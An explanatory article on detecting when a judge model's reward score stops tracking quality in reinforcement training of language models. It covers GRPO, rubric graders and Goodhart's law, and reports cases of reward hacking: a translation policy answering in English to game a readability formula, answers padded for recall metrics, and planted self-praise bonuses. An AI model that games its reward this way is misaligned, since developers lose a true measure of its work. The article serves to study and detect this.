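# Detecting when a judge model's score stops tracking quality during reinforcement training

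## What is a judge model, and when has its score diverged from quality?

A judge model is an automatic scorer whose scores serve as the reward when developers train a language model by reinforcement learning. The policy (the model in training) writes outputs, the judge model scores each one, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring outputs more likely. In mathematics and programming, a short program can often check whether an answer is right, and the reward can be based on the result. Developers use a judge model for outputs that no such program can check, such as translations, medical advice and short stories. The judge's score is called the proxy score because it stands in for true quality, which means whatever the developers want from the output.

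A judge model's score works as a proxy for quality while the two rise together. In some runs, the score keeps rising while the outputs stop improving or get worse. The score's curve looks much the same whether or not quality is still improving.

### One training step

Many current runs use an algorithm named Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). A step begins with a prompt, for which the policy samples a group of different outputs (64 per question in the original work). The judge scores each one. GRPO then compares the scores only with each other. For output $i$ with score $r_i$, it computes an advantage

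$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)},$$

the distance from the group's average in units of the group's standard deviation. Finally the algorithm updates the policy. As *COPO* (2025) puts it in describing the method, outputs above the group average become more likely and outputs below it less likely. In the basic version every token of an output gets the same advantage, so a good sentence in a poor answer goes down with the rest.

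Suppose four outputs score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The mean is 0.5, the standard deviation is about 0.22, and the advantages are −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. If the judge had added 0.1 to all four scores, the advantages would be the same. Uniform leniency therefore does no harm, but the judge does need to get the order of the outputs and the gaps between their scores right. If all the outputs get the same score, the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from the group, a limitation that *RePO* (2025) points out.

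Dividing by the group's standard deviation can also turn a small difference in score into a large advantage. If three outputs score 0.80 and a fourth scores 0.82, the fourth gets an advantage of +1.73. That is larger than the best output's advantage in the first group, even though the lead is only 0.02. The calculation is the same whether the lead reflects better writing or a quirk of the judge.

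Most training recipes also track the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's outputs have moved from those of the starting model. To estimate it, one samples outputs from the current policy and averages the logarithm of the ratio of each output's probability under that policy to its probability under the starting model. The divergence is zero when the two models are identical. *DeepSeekMath* included it as a penalty in the training objective, with a weight of 0.04. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) instead treats it as a limit that the policy must stay within while it is optimized for the proxy score.

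KL divergence measures quite well how far a policy has moved during training, but not in which direction. It grew steadily throughout reinforcement training in the OpenAI experiments reported in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Gao and colleagues note that some changes to a policy raise KL divergence without affecting either the proxy score or quality, and that a tiny, well-targeted change can alter behaviour a great deal.

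### Four kinds of judge

The oldest kind of judge model in common use is the learned reward model. Developers collect pairs of outputs, have people mark the better output in each pair, and train a model to predict the choice. Gao and colleagues' reward models were GPT-3 models with an extra output layer that returns a single number.

A prompted language model needs no such training: it receives the question, the output and grading instructions, and returns a grade. One of the set-ups in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) takes a grade from 1 to 10, rescales it to lie between 0 and 1, and uses it directly as reward. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) compares this approach with learned reward models on the same 8-billion-parameter policy, trained on chat prompts that have no checkable answer. On the hard prompts of ArenaHard 2.0, a benchmark of difficult user requests, the starting model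 scored 22.4. Training against two learned reward models brought it to 25.4 and 26.4; training against a prompted model of the policy's own size brought it to 32.7. (ArenaHard itself relies on a language-model judge, so the comparison shows which reward pleases such a judge more, and only indirectly which one yields better answers.)

A rubric grader is a language model that marks an output against a list of weighted criteria, usually specific to one prompt, judging each criterion as met or not met. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a typical scoring rule, which adds the weights of the desirable criteria that the output meets and the undesirable ones that it avoids, then divides by the total weight. For example, a rubric for a question about a painkiller might have two desirable criteria, naming the maximum daily dose (weight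 5) and advising a doctor's visit if the pain persists (weight 3), and one undesirable criterion, recommending antibiotics (weight 2). An answer that names the dose but neither advises a doctor's visit nor recommends antibiotics scores (5 + 2)/10, or 0.7.

This kind of reward has spread fast enough that Shan and Shao (2026) wrote *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*. *Autorubric* (2026) reports a cost of about $12 for grading 50 training steps on instruction-following prompts, each with about seven expert-written criteria. In large-scale training, DeepSeek dropped conventional learned reward models for its V4 series. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), training on tasks that are hard to verify now uses rubric-guided data and a judge that writes out its evaluation. The policy itself is the judge, and reinforcement learning trains its judging as well.

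A text metric scores an output by a fixed procedure, often by counting overlap with another text. *MaskSearch* (2025), which trained models to answer questions by searching, tried using token-level recall as the reward, meaning the share of the correct answer's words that appear in the output. The policy learned to pad its answers with irrelevant material, since more words meant more chances of a match, and its performance under a model-based evaluation dropped well below that of policies trained on other rewards.

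The borders between the kinds are loose, and developers mix them. For the translation models in the *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026), Google combined five judges in one run:

- MetricX, a translation metric that is itself a trained model
- AutoMQM, a language model fine-tuned to mark translation errors
- chrF, which counts overlapping character sequences
- a prompted language model that penalises unnatural phrasing
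- a general reward model

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's model family, describes a reward system for more than 20 tasks, each with its own scoring criteria.

All of these scores can also be classed as reference-based or reference-free, a distinction that *VerifyBench* (2025) states formally. A reference-based score depends on the prompt, the output and a reference, which is a trusted answer or translation to compare with the output, while a reference-free score depends on at most the prompt and the output. The same judge can often give either kind of score. Google ran MetricX without a reference by leaving that input empty, and *Rubrics as Rewards* tests its 1-to-10 grader with and without a reference answer. Even for open-ended questions, which have no single correct answer, *MiniMax-M1* (2025) pairs each question with a reference and gives the policy −1, 0 or 1 for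 an output that is worse than, similar to or better than the reference.

### A widening gap and a reversal

Proxy divergence means that the proxy score rises by more than true quality does. In milder cases, quality still improves, but more slowly than the score suggests. In severe cases, called reversal, quality falls while the score rises. The invented numbers below show two runs with identical proxy scores. Both quality columns use the same 0-to-1 scale as the proxy.

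| Checkpoint (invented scores) | Proxy score, both runs | True quality, run A | True quality, run B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Step 200 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Step 400 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.47 |

In run A, the gap between the proxy score and true quality widens from 0.07 at step 200 to 0.18 at step 400. The proxy score of 0.80 overstates quality, but stopping at step 200 would also be a mistake, because true quality still rises by 0.04 over the last 200 steps. In run B, the step-200 model is the best, and the final model is worse than the starting model. Someone who sees only the proxy scores can't tell the two runs apart.

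The gap between two scores can be measured only if they share a scale, which they rarely do without adjustment. A reward model's raw output has no natural zero, so Gao and colleagues shifted their scores to make the starting policy average zero, and rescaled them, before comparing them. A reversal is easier to define because it requires only that one score rises while the other falls.

Published terms do not help much here. Aouad and colleagues define "overoptimization" as reversal, the regime where raising the proxy reward lowers the true reward. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of true quality, a bias term and noise, and uses "reward hacking" for cases where the bias term grows while true quality stays flat or falls. Run A meets neither definition, although its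 proxy score overstates the progress by more than half.

Both patterns, a widening gap and a reversal, appear in a medical training run by Mahmoud and colleagues, who used the small model GPT-4o-mini as the rubric grader. The training reward rose sharply. When a panel of three much stronger judges applied the same rubrics to the same answers, the reward rose far less and then levelled off. On HealthBench, a separate set of health questions with its own rubrics, the policy's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. This was a reversal from the peak, but the final model still scored above the starting one. "Quality fell" can mean a fall from the peak or from the starting score, so it helps to check which one an author means.

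The onset is the training step at which divergence begins. The curves are noisy and usually separate gradually, so the onset depends on the rule used to define it. Wang and colleagues deliberately introduced a flaw by adding a fixed bonus to a judge's score whenever an output showed a chosen feature, such as praise of itself, so they always knew how much of the score was bonus. They set the onset at the first step where two smoothed curves both cross their thresholds. One curve tracks the gap between the scores with and without the bonus, and the other tracks the share of top-scoring outputs that show the feature. They repeated this with twelve pairs of thresholds and chose the step that came up most often.

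For self-praise on instruction-following prompts, the estimated onset varied only from step 478 to step 492, depending on the threshold. With a bonus for a particular output format, it varied from step 301 to step 443. The choice of threshold therefore moved the onset by up to 142 steps, even though the researchers had planted the flaw and could measure it directly.

### What takes the place of true quality

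Outside such experiments, the training log doesn't include true quality. If developers could compute it at every step, they would use it as the reward and need no proxy. Human judgement is the closest substitute, but there are too many outputs for people to read. At 64 outputs per question, a batch of sixteen questions produces 1,024 new outputs at every step. Even reading only a sample takes a lot of labelling. Gao and colleagues point out that the differences of interest are small, so each measurement needs many labels, and tracing a curve needs many measurements. For this reason, they used a large reward model instead of human labels.

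Human evaluation tends to come late and cover only a few checkpoints. Google had professional translators mark the errors in TranslateGemma's output after the models were finished. On English to German, the MetricX error score had improved from 1.63 to 1.19 (lower is better), but the translators found the largest model no better than the one it started from, scoring it 2.3 against 2.2 (also lower is better). On Japanese to English they found it worse, 13.4 against 11.6, because it mistranslated names. The *TranslateGemma Technical Report* does not establish that reinforcement training did the damage, because the human and automatic tests used different texts and the models had also gone through supervised training first. The human evaluation also came too late to show at which step anything went wrong.

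Every detection method therefore substitutes another measurement for true quality. Often this is a held-out evaluator, meaning a judge, metric or group of raters whose scores never enter the reward. Sometimes it is a property of the outputs or the policy, such as length or KL divergence. Each substitute has its own errors. Mahmoud and colleagues say that their panel is not ground truth. Its members agree with human graders about as well as human graders agree with each other, which still leaves considerable disagreement.

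The substitute also has to be independent of whichever part of the reward is being checked. *Autorubric* checked a trained policy by having a second judge grade newly generated answers. The result pointed the same way as the first judge's, but the paper calls it inconclusive because both the answers and the judge had changed. *Rubricon* (2026) trains policies on automatically generated rubrics for 1,204 HealthBench prompts and tests them on 500 others against rubrics that experts wrote. This is a fair test of the generated rubrics, but the same model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, applies the rubrics in both training and testing. If it credits answers for things they do not contain, the test scores can rise along with the reward.

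## How can readability rise while translation quality falls?

Proxy divergence is easiest to see when the reward adds two scores and one rises while the other falls. This happened when Ichihara and colleagues (2025) trained three small language models to translate English into easy-to-read Japanese, which is useful for children, non-native speakers and emergency notices. The reward was the sum of an accuracy score and a readability score. One model's readability score rose steeply, partly because it had stopped translating and answered in English.

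### What the two scores measure

The accuracy score was BLEURT, a reference-based metric built on the language model BERT. *BLEURT* (2020) describes a model that learns from human ratings to score how well one text matches another, rather than counting the words they share. A higher score means a closer match.

The readability score, jReadability, is a formula and involves no language model. Lee and Hasebe, in *Readability measurement of Japanese texts based on levelled corpora*, fitted it by linear regression to passages from 83 textbooks for learners of Japanese and to transcripts of parliamentary debates, sorted into six levels of difficulty:

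$$X = 11.724 - 0.056L - 0.126K - 0.042W - 0.145V - 0.044U.$$

Here $L$ is the average number of words per sentence. The other four variables are the percentages of words that are of Chinese origin ($K$), native Japanese ($W$), verbs ($V$) and auxiliary verbs ($U$). A higher score means an easier text. One of their beginners' passages has 8.56 words per sentence, 9.09% words of Chinese origin, 63.64% native words, 2.60% verbs and 22.08% auxiliary verbs. It scores 6.08, which is in the easiest level (5.5 to 6.4).

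The formula doesn't use the English source, so an easy sentence scores well whatever it was supposed to translate. The PyPI page for *jreadability*, an unofficial Python version of the formula, gives a score of 6.438 for the Japanese text meaning "Good morning! The weather is nice today." The text would get the same score if a model produced it as the translation of a court ruling.

All five variables also lower the score, so a text can score higher by having less of everything the formula counts. An English sentence contains no Japanese words of either kind. If the software that splits and labels the words also finds no Japanese verbs in it, a 20-word English sentence scores 11.724 − 0.056 × 20, or about 10.6, far above the easiest Japanese. Lee and Hasebe warn that a score outside the range 0.5 to 6.4 means the text has some characteristic the formula can't handle properly. In their earlier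 slides, *Introducing a Readability Evaluation System for Japanese Language Education*, Hasebe and Lee (2015) also caution that very short texts may get inaccurate scores. When used as a reward, the formula scored everything the policy wrote, including text its designers would have set aside.

### Three models, one reward

Ichihara and colleagues started from three instruction-tuned models with about 3 billion parameters each: Qwen2.5, Llama 3.2 and Sarashina, which specialises in Japanese. They trained on test sets from the 2021 to 2023 editions of WMT, an annual machine translation conference, and evaluated on the 2024 set. For each English text, the policy sampled eight outputs.

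They used GPT-4o-mini as a held-out evaluator to compare each trained policy's translations with the starting model's, considering both accuracy and readability. A win rate of 50% means no improvement. Besides ordinary GRPO, they tried Dr. GRPO, which omits division by the group's standard deviation, and their own variant, MO-GRPO, which normalises each reward separately before adding them.

The fourth column below is the sum of the two test scores. The readability figures lie between 0 and 1, so the experimenters evidently rescaled the formula's output.

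| Model and training (English to Japanese) | BLEURT | jReadability | Sum | Win rate against starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarashina, before training | 0.66 | 0.70 | 1.36 | 50.0% |
| Sarashina, GRPO | 0.62 | 0.86 | 1.48 | 66.0% |
| Sarashina, Dr. GRPO | 0.67 | 0.73 | 1.40 | 68.4% |
| Sarashina, MO-GRPO | 0.69 | 0.76 | 1.45 | 76.8% |
| Qwen, before training | 0.67 | 0.66 | 1.33 | 50.0% |
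| Qwen, GRPO | 0.65 | 0.74 | 1.39 | 53.0% |
| Qwen, Dr. GRPO | 0.67 | 0.66 | 1.33 | 69.6% |
| Qwen, MO-GRPO | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.34 | 88.8% |
| Llama, before training | 0.65 | 0.67 | 1.32 | 50.0% |
| Llama, GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1.50 | 35.6% |
| Llama, Dr. GRPO | 0.63 | 0.77 | 1.40 | 42.6% |
| Llama, MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 1.35 | 68.8% |

Of the three training methods, GRPO reached the highest sum of BLEURT and jReadability for every model, but also the lowest win rate. With Llama, ranking the methods by sum gives the exact reverse of ranking them by win rate. GRPO raised the sum it was trained to maximize, since the Llama policy lost 0.05 of BLEURT and gained 0.23 of jReadability, a net gain of 0.18. But GPT-4o-mini preferred its translations to the starting model's only 35.6% of the time.

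Results for larger models were mixed. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen, GRPO raised jReadability from 0.66 to 0.69 and left BLEURT at 0.68, so there was no visible trade-off. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama, jReadability rose from 0.89 to 0.92 and BLEURT fell from 0.59 to 0.57. This Llama's scores before training were already close to those of the smaller Llama policy that had started writing in English, so the larger model may well have often answered in English from the start.

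### The same failure in Chinese

jReadability works only for Japanese, so for English-to-Chinese translation the experimenters replaced it with TRank. This is a neural readability model that Trokhymovych, Sen and Gerlach (2024), in *An Open Multilingual System for Scoring Readability of Wikipedia*, built to compare encyclopedia articles across languages. They trained it on pairs of English articles, one from the ordinary Wikipedia and one from its simplified edition, to give the harder article the higher score. It then ranked more than 80% of pairs correctly in each of their test sets, which cover 14 languages. Chinese is not one of the 14, and Trokhymovych and colleagues describe the scores for languages outside the training data as approximations. They also tested whole-article readability only, and warn that the model might not generalise to other kinds of writing.

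Higher TRank scores mean harder text, so Ichihara and colleagues multiplied them by −1 before adding the BLEURT score. The Llama policy again produced text in the wrong language. To measure how often, they ran a language detector on the outputs and compared the number it classed as Chinese with the number for the reference translations, which was 851.

They then patched the reward so that any output the detector did not recognise as Chinese received a TRank score of 10, a large penalty given that the starting model averaged −2.44.

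| Llama, English to Chinese | BLEURT | Non-Chinese output | Win rate against starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.69 | 14.7% | 50.0% |
| GRPO | 0.62 | 68.7% | 33.2% |
| Dr. GRPO | 0.60 | 70.7% | 28.3% |
| MO-GRPO | 0.71 | 5.6% | 71.7% |
| GRPO, with penalty | 0.70 | 1.2% | 71.5% |
| Dr. GRPO, with penalty | 0.70 | 1.2% | 69.6% |
| MO-GRPO, with penalty | 0.71 | 0.6% | 74.0% |

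The patch, a simple language check, raised ordinary GRPO's win rate from 33.2% to 71.5%, within three points of MO-GRPO's. So most of the damage in this run came from one loophole, which the check closed. But someone had to know about the loophole to write the check. Separate normalisation had already reduced the problem without that knowledge, though it still left 5.6% of outputs in the wrong language.

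### Why the readability score dominated

Adding two scores with equal weight doesn't give them equal influence on training. GRPO computes the advantage from the total reward $R = R_1 + \dots + R_K$, whose standard deviation within the group is $\sigma$. To find how closely the advantage $A$ follows one of the rewards, start with their covariance:

$$\text{Cov}(R_i, A) = \frac{\sigma_i^2 + \sum_{j \neq i} \text{Cov}(R_i, R_j)}{\sigma},$$

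where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of reward $i$. The advantage has a standard deviation of 1, so dividing by $\sigma_i$ gives the correlation. If the rewards are uncorrelated with each other, the sum of covariances vanishes and only a ratio remains:

$$\text{Corr}(R_i, A) = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sigma}, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \dots + \sigma_K^2}.$$

(The derivation assumes a large group, so that the sample statistics match the true ones. With eight outputs it holds only roughly.)

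In the study's toy case, two uncorrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5. Their sum has a standard deviation of √26, about 5.10, so its correlation is 1/5.10 ≈ 0.20 with the first reward and 5/5.10 ≈ 0.98 with the second. An output's advantage therefore depends almost entirely on the second reward, whatever the first one measures.

MO-GRPO subtracts each reward's mean and divides by its standard deviation before adding the rewards together. Each reward then has a standard deviation of 1, their sum has a standard deviation of √2, and each correlates with the advantage at 1/√2 ≈ 0.71. The rewards' units also no longer matter. Expressing readability on a scale of 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 1 would multiply its influence under GRPO but leave the advantages under MO-GRPO unchanged.

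Dr. GRPO does not help with this problem. It omits the step that divides the whole advantage by a constant, and that step does not change the advantage's correlation with each reward.

The translation scores fit this pattern, with readability varying more than translation quality. On the social-media texts, the largest part of the 2024 test set, the starting Llama model's Japanese translations had a standard deviation of 0.093 on BLEURT and 0.225 on jReadability. If the two scores were uncorrelated, their correlations with the advantage would be about 0.38 and 0.92. For Chinese, the standard deviations were 0.096 on BLEURT and 1.047 on TRank, which would give correlations of 0.09 and nearly 1. These figures are only a rough guide because they describe variation between different source texts, whereas GRPO compares outputs for the same text. During training, Ichihara and colleagues found that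 jReadability's standard deviation stayed above BLEURT's throughout the Sarashina run.

Unequal variance alone doesn't explain why BLEURT fell. A correlation of 0.38, or even 0.09, is still positive, so BLEURT should have risen slowly. The covariance term that the simplified formula drops can account for the fall. An English answer scores high on readability and probably low on BLEURT, so the two rewards move in opposite directions when some outputs in a group are in English. Suppose the toy rewards had a correlation of −0.5 instead of zero. Their covariance would be −2.5, the total's standard deviation would be √21 ≈ 4.58, and the first reward's correlation with the advantage would be (1 − 2.5)/4.58 ≈ −0.33. Training would then push the first reward down. If the rewards were normalised separately, both would have a correlation of +0.5 with the advantage.

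Two rewards conflict more directly in an instruction-following experiment by Ichihara and colleagues, who trained on AlpacaFarm, a set of general user requests. One reward came from a reward model that tends to prefer long answers, and the other was for staying within 10% of a reference answer's length. GRPO raised the Llama policy's reward-model score from 5.26 to 5.56 but lowered its length score from 0.42 to 0.37. MO-GRPO left both scores almost unchanged, at 5.28 and 0.42, which the researchers consider the best behaviour in such a conflict. They may be right, but the comparison includes no held-out evaluator, so we can't tell whether GRPO's answers became worse or just longer.

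### Evidence from outside translation

Variance dominance also occurs without language or faulty judges. In a simulated control task with four rewards, Ichihara and colleagues set the standard deviation of the first reward to 2 and left the others unchanged. GRPO and MO-GRPO scored about the same on that reward (0.37 and 0.36), but the other three totaled 0.77 under GRPO and 1.03 under MO-GRPO.

*Two is better than one* (2026) trains a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with two rewards and changes only whether they are normalised before or after being added. Adding them before normalising substantially lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and the gap widened after step 160. *CorrGRPO* (2026) gives an example with three rewards in which the one on the largest scale accounts for 91% of the total's variance.

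*GDPO* (2026) proposes nearly the same remedy as MO-GRPO, but also normalises across the whole batch. It identifies another problem with adding scores before normalising them. An output that scores 1 on accuracy and 0 on format has the same total as one that scores 0 and 1, so GRPO gives both the same advantage. Normalising each score separately can distinguish them if the two scores vary by different amounts. In the paper's tests, this method preserved more distinct advantage values than GRPO, and the difference grew with the number of outputs per prompt.

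Separate normalisation fully equalises influence only when the rewards are uncorrelated or there are just two of them. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that positively correlated rewards still raise each other's covariance with the total. If two of three normalised rewards are identical and the third is independent, the identical rewards each correlate with the advantage at 0.89 and the third at 0.45. A developer who adds a second readability formula to the reward therefore brings the weight on readability closer to double, perhaps without intending to.

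### Where the signals disagree

The Llama results are easy to interpret because all the evidence except the readability score indicated worse translations. BLEURT and the win rate both fell, and anyone who opened the outputs would have seen that they were in the wrong language.

Sarashina's result is harder to interpret. Under GRPO its BLEURT score fell from 0.66 to 0.62, nearly as large a drop as Llama's, yet GPT-4o-mini preferred its translations to the starting model's 66.0% of the time. The translations may have improved for the purpose at hand. Simpler wording can move an output away from an ordinary reference translation without making it wrong, and BLEURT would then penalise the change the developers wanted. Alternatively, GPT-4o-mini may have overrated the simpler text and missed lost meaning, since its instructions covered readability as well as accuracy. Ichihara and colleagues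 saw behaviour resembling reward hacking in sample outputs, which favours the second explanation, but they ran no human evaluation to settle the question. A fall in BLEURT is therefore a reason to read the translations, but it doesn't by itself prove that quality fell.

Qwen trained with MO-GRPO won 88.8% of comparisons, the best result in the Japanese experiment, even though its BLEURT score stayed at 0.67 and its jReadability rose only from 0.66 to 0.67. With Dr. GRPO, neither score changed to two decimal places, yet the policy still won 69.6%. GPT-4o-mini's judgments must reflect some difference that the two averages do not capture. It could be a real improvement, such as fewer badly broken sentences, or it could be a stylistic habit that this evaluator favors.

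The size of the readability gain also doesn't distinguish good runs from bad ones. In the Chinese experiment without the penalty, GRPO improved TRank by 0.47 for Qwen and 0.54 for Llama, but Qwen's policy won 53.9% of comparisons and Llama's won 33.2%.

### What the sum concealed

Someone watching only the summed reward would have rated Llama's GRPO run the most successful of the nine in the Japanese table. The training code already computes the two component scores in order to add them, and plotting them separately shows readability rising while BLEURT falls. The same data also give each component's standard deviation within groups and its correlation with the advantage. A correlation near or below zero shows that training is no longer optimizing for that component, possibly before its average has changed noticeably.

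Scoring the same prompts at every checkpoint keeps changes in the mix of texts from distorting the component curves. The starting Llama model averaged 0.43 on jReadability for news and 0.74 for social media. That 0.31 difference is larger than the entire 0.23 gain from GRPO training, so a few batches with an unusual mix of texts could create a false trend or hide a real one.

Plotting the scores separately would also fail to reveal a policy that exploited both, and BLEURT has weaknesses too. Here the flaw that the policy exploited was in only one of the two scores, so the other could reveal it.

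## Why does optimising a score separate it from what it measures?

The Llama policy that answered in English found outputs to which a readability formula gives meaningless scores. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind the law: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Some only slow the growth of quality, while others can reverse it.

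### Four mechanisms

Regressional Goodhart requires only an imperfect correlation between score and quality. Suppose a judge grades a hundred summaries and sometimes overlooks an invented fact. The summary with the highest score is probably good, but its score is probably too high, because scoring errors in a summary's favour help it reach the top.

In the extremal case, optimisation pushes outputs out of the range where score and quality were correlated. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model whose training data contains only cases where the longer answer is better. The model learns to always score longer answers higher, and the policy then writes answers far longer than any in the data. The English "translations" are another example. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the regressional case to interpolation and the extremal case to extrapolation, and describes the extremal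 case as harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply.

Informative answers tend to be longer, so a reward model may also use length as a sign of quality. But length doesn't cause quality, so padding an answer doesn't make it more informative, even at lengths that are common in the training data.

In adversarial Goodhart, an agent tries to game the measure. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes production systems in which an optimiser rewrote prompts to get higher scores from a language-model judge, and some of the results mimicked the judge's phrasing. Whether this counts as adversarial depends on how much intent the term requires, since trial and error can find such phrasing without any understanding of the judge. Gao and colleagues reserve the term for a policy that actively manipulates the proxy. They thought their own models were too weak to do this and warned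 that their results might not hold for stronger ones.

### When half the gain is real

The regressional case is simple enough to calculate. Let the proxy score be $S = Q + Z$, where $Q$ is true quality and $Z$ is independent noise, both normally distributed. Gao and colleagues show that an output with score $s$ has an expected quality of

$$E[Q \mid S = s] = E[Q] + (s - E[S])\,\frac{\text{Var}(Q)}{\text{Var}(Q) + \text{Var}(Z)}.$$

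If the two variances are equal, the fraction is one half. An output that scores two points above average is then expected to be one point better than average, and the other point is due to luck.

Suppose quality and noise each have a standard deviation of 1, and someone picks the highest-scoring output from a batch. In a batch of 8, that output's score is on average about 2.0 above the mean and its quality about 1.0 above. In a batch of 64, the figures are about 3.3 and 1.7. The gap between score and quality grows from 1.0 to 1.7, but quality rises by the same amount, so the harder selection is still worthwhile. This is the milder form of proxy divergence, and noise of this kind never causes a reversal, however hard the selection.

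The fraction depends on how much the outputs under comparison differ in quality. If a policy improves until nearly all its outputs are good, and the judge stays as noisy as before, a smaller share of each further gain in score is real. (The more variable of two summed rewards dominates training for much the same reason.)

For reinforcement training to exploit a judge's errors, they must also recur with some feature of the text, such as its length or confident tone. If a judge randomly gives the same text a 6 and then an 8, the policy has nothing to learn from the difference, and such errors largely cancel out over many training steps.

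### What a safe proxy would require

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a proxy is safe to optimise regardless of the path training takes. Write $J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)$ and $J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$ for the average proxy score and average true quality of a policy $\pi$. The two measures form a hackable pair if the set of possible policies contains some $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for which

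$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi').$$

Moving from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then raises the score and lowers quality. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is unhackable, meaning that no change of policy can raise the score while lowering quality.

The paper's example is a cleaning robot, but the same arithmetic applies to rubrics. Suppose readers want an answer to be correct, clear and sourced, with one point for each, and the rubric checks only whether it is correct and clear. For any two individual answers, the one with the higher rubric score is at least as good as the other. This would no longer hold if the rubric checked only correctness. An answer that is correct but neither clear nor sourced would outscore one that is clear and sourced but wrong, 1 to 0, although readers value them at 1 and 2.

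Even the two-criterion rubric fails when it is used to compare policies that choose their outputs at random, as language models do. Suppose policy A always writes answers that are correct and sourced but unclear, so its rubric score is 1 and its quality is 2. Policy B writes a correct, clear but unsourced answer 60% of the time and a worthless one otherwise, so its score and quality both average 1.2. Moving from A to B raises the score by 0.2 but lowers quality by 0.8.

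Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. Over the set of all such policies, a pair of measures is unhackable only if both rank every policy the same way or one gives all policies the same value. The problem remains even among policies that already score well. So no judge that is informative but imperfect can come with a guarantee against hacking. This doesn't mean that a particular training run will go wrong, because the definition, which Skalse and colleagues call conservative, counts every pair of policies, however unlikely training is to move from one to the other.

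*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives a later definition that is closer to what developers usually worry about. It assumes a proxy that correlates with true reward under a base policy, and calls the result reward hacking if optimising the proxy leaves true reward below the base policy's level. The medical run by Mahmoud and colleagues would not qualify, because the final model still scored above the starting one.

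### The overoptimisation curves

Theorems about possible policies don't establish what training usually does. Gao and colleagues measured this in 2022. They replaced human labellers with a "gold" model, the 6-billion-parameter reward model from OpenAI's InstructGPT project, and defined its score as true quality. The gold model labelled pairs of outputs, always marking the higher-scoring one as better. They then trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on about 90,000 of these comparisons.

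The experimenters optimised the outputs of a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either reinforcement learning with PPO, an algorithm older than GRPO, or best-of-$n$ sampling. Best-of-$n$ sampling leaves the policy unchanged and keeps whichever of $n$ outputs has the highest proxy score. With both methods, the gold score rose and later fell.

They plotted the gold score against $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and fitted two curves:

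$$Q_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad Q_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d).$$

The logarithm is natural, quality starts at zero, and $a$ and $b$ take different values for the two methods. Roughly, $a$ sets how fast quality rises and $b$ sets how strongly it declines. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula from data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and tested its predictions up to $n = 60{,}000$. The reinforcement-learning formula has an infinite slope at zero, so it probably fails for very small $d$.

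With illustrative values $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, the reinforcement-learning curve peaks where its derivative, $a - b - b \log d$, is zero. That gives $\log d = 1$, or $d = 2.72$, where quality is 1.36. Quality returns to its starting value when $\log d = a/b = 2$, at $d = 7.39$. The last column below uses $b = 0.4$ instead.

| Distance $d$ | KL divergence | Quality, $b = 0.5$ | Quality, $b = 0.4$ |
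|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2.72 | 7.4 | 1.36 | 1.63 |
| 4.48 | 20.1 | 1.12 | 1.79 |
| 7.39 | 54.6 | 0.00 | 1.48 |

Reducing $b$ by a fifth moves the peak from a KL divergence of 7.4 to 20.1. At the KL divergence where the policy with the original $b$ has lost its entire gain, the policy with the smaller $b$ is still better than the first policy was at its peak.

Whatever its constants, the formula predicts that quality returns to its starting value at 2.72 times the distance $d$ at which it peaks. Without a KL penalty, $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps in these experiments, so a run that peaked at step 200 would be back at its starting quality by about step 540. The medical run peaked at step 200, and the formula predicts that it would lose 57% of its gain by step 450, but it lost only a quarter. That run used a different algorithm, a different kind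 of judge and a different measure of quality, so the mismatch doesn't refute the formula, but it suggests that even the shape of the decline may not carry over to other setups.

The proxy score does not show when the gold score peaks. At larger distances, the proxy score rose roughly linearly with $d$, while the gold score levelled off and then fell. Gao and colleagues couldn't find a satisfactory formula for the proxy scores.

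*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* attributes the amount by which $a$ falls below the slope of the proxy score to regressional Goodhart, and $b$ mostly to extremal Goodhart. In the reinforcement-learning runs, larger reward models had a smaller $b$ and almost the same $a$. This fits the idea that a better judge stays accurate further from its training data but still scores some noise as quality.

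Policy size made surprisingly little difference. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. This evidence is weak because it covers only two policy sizes.

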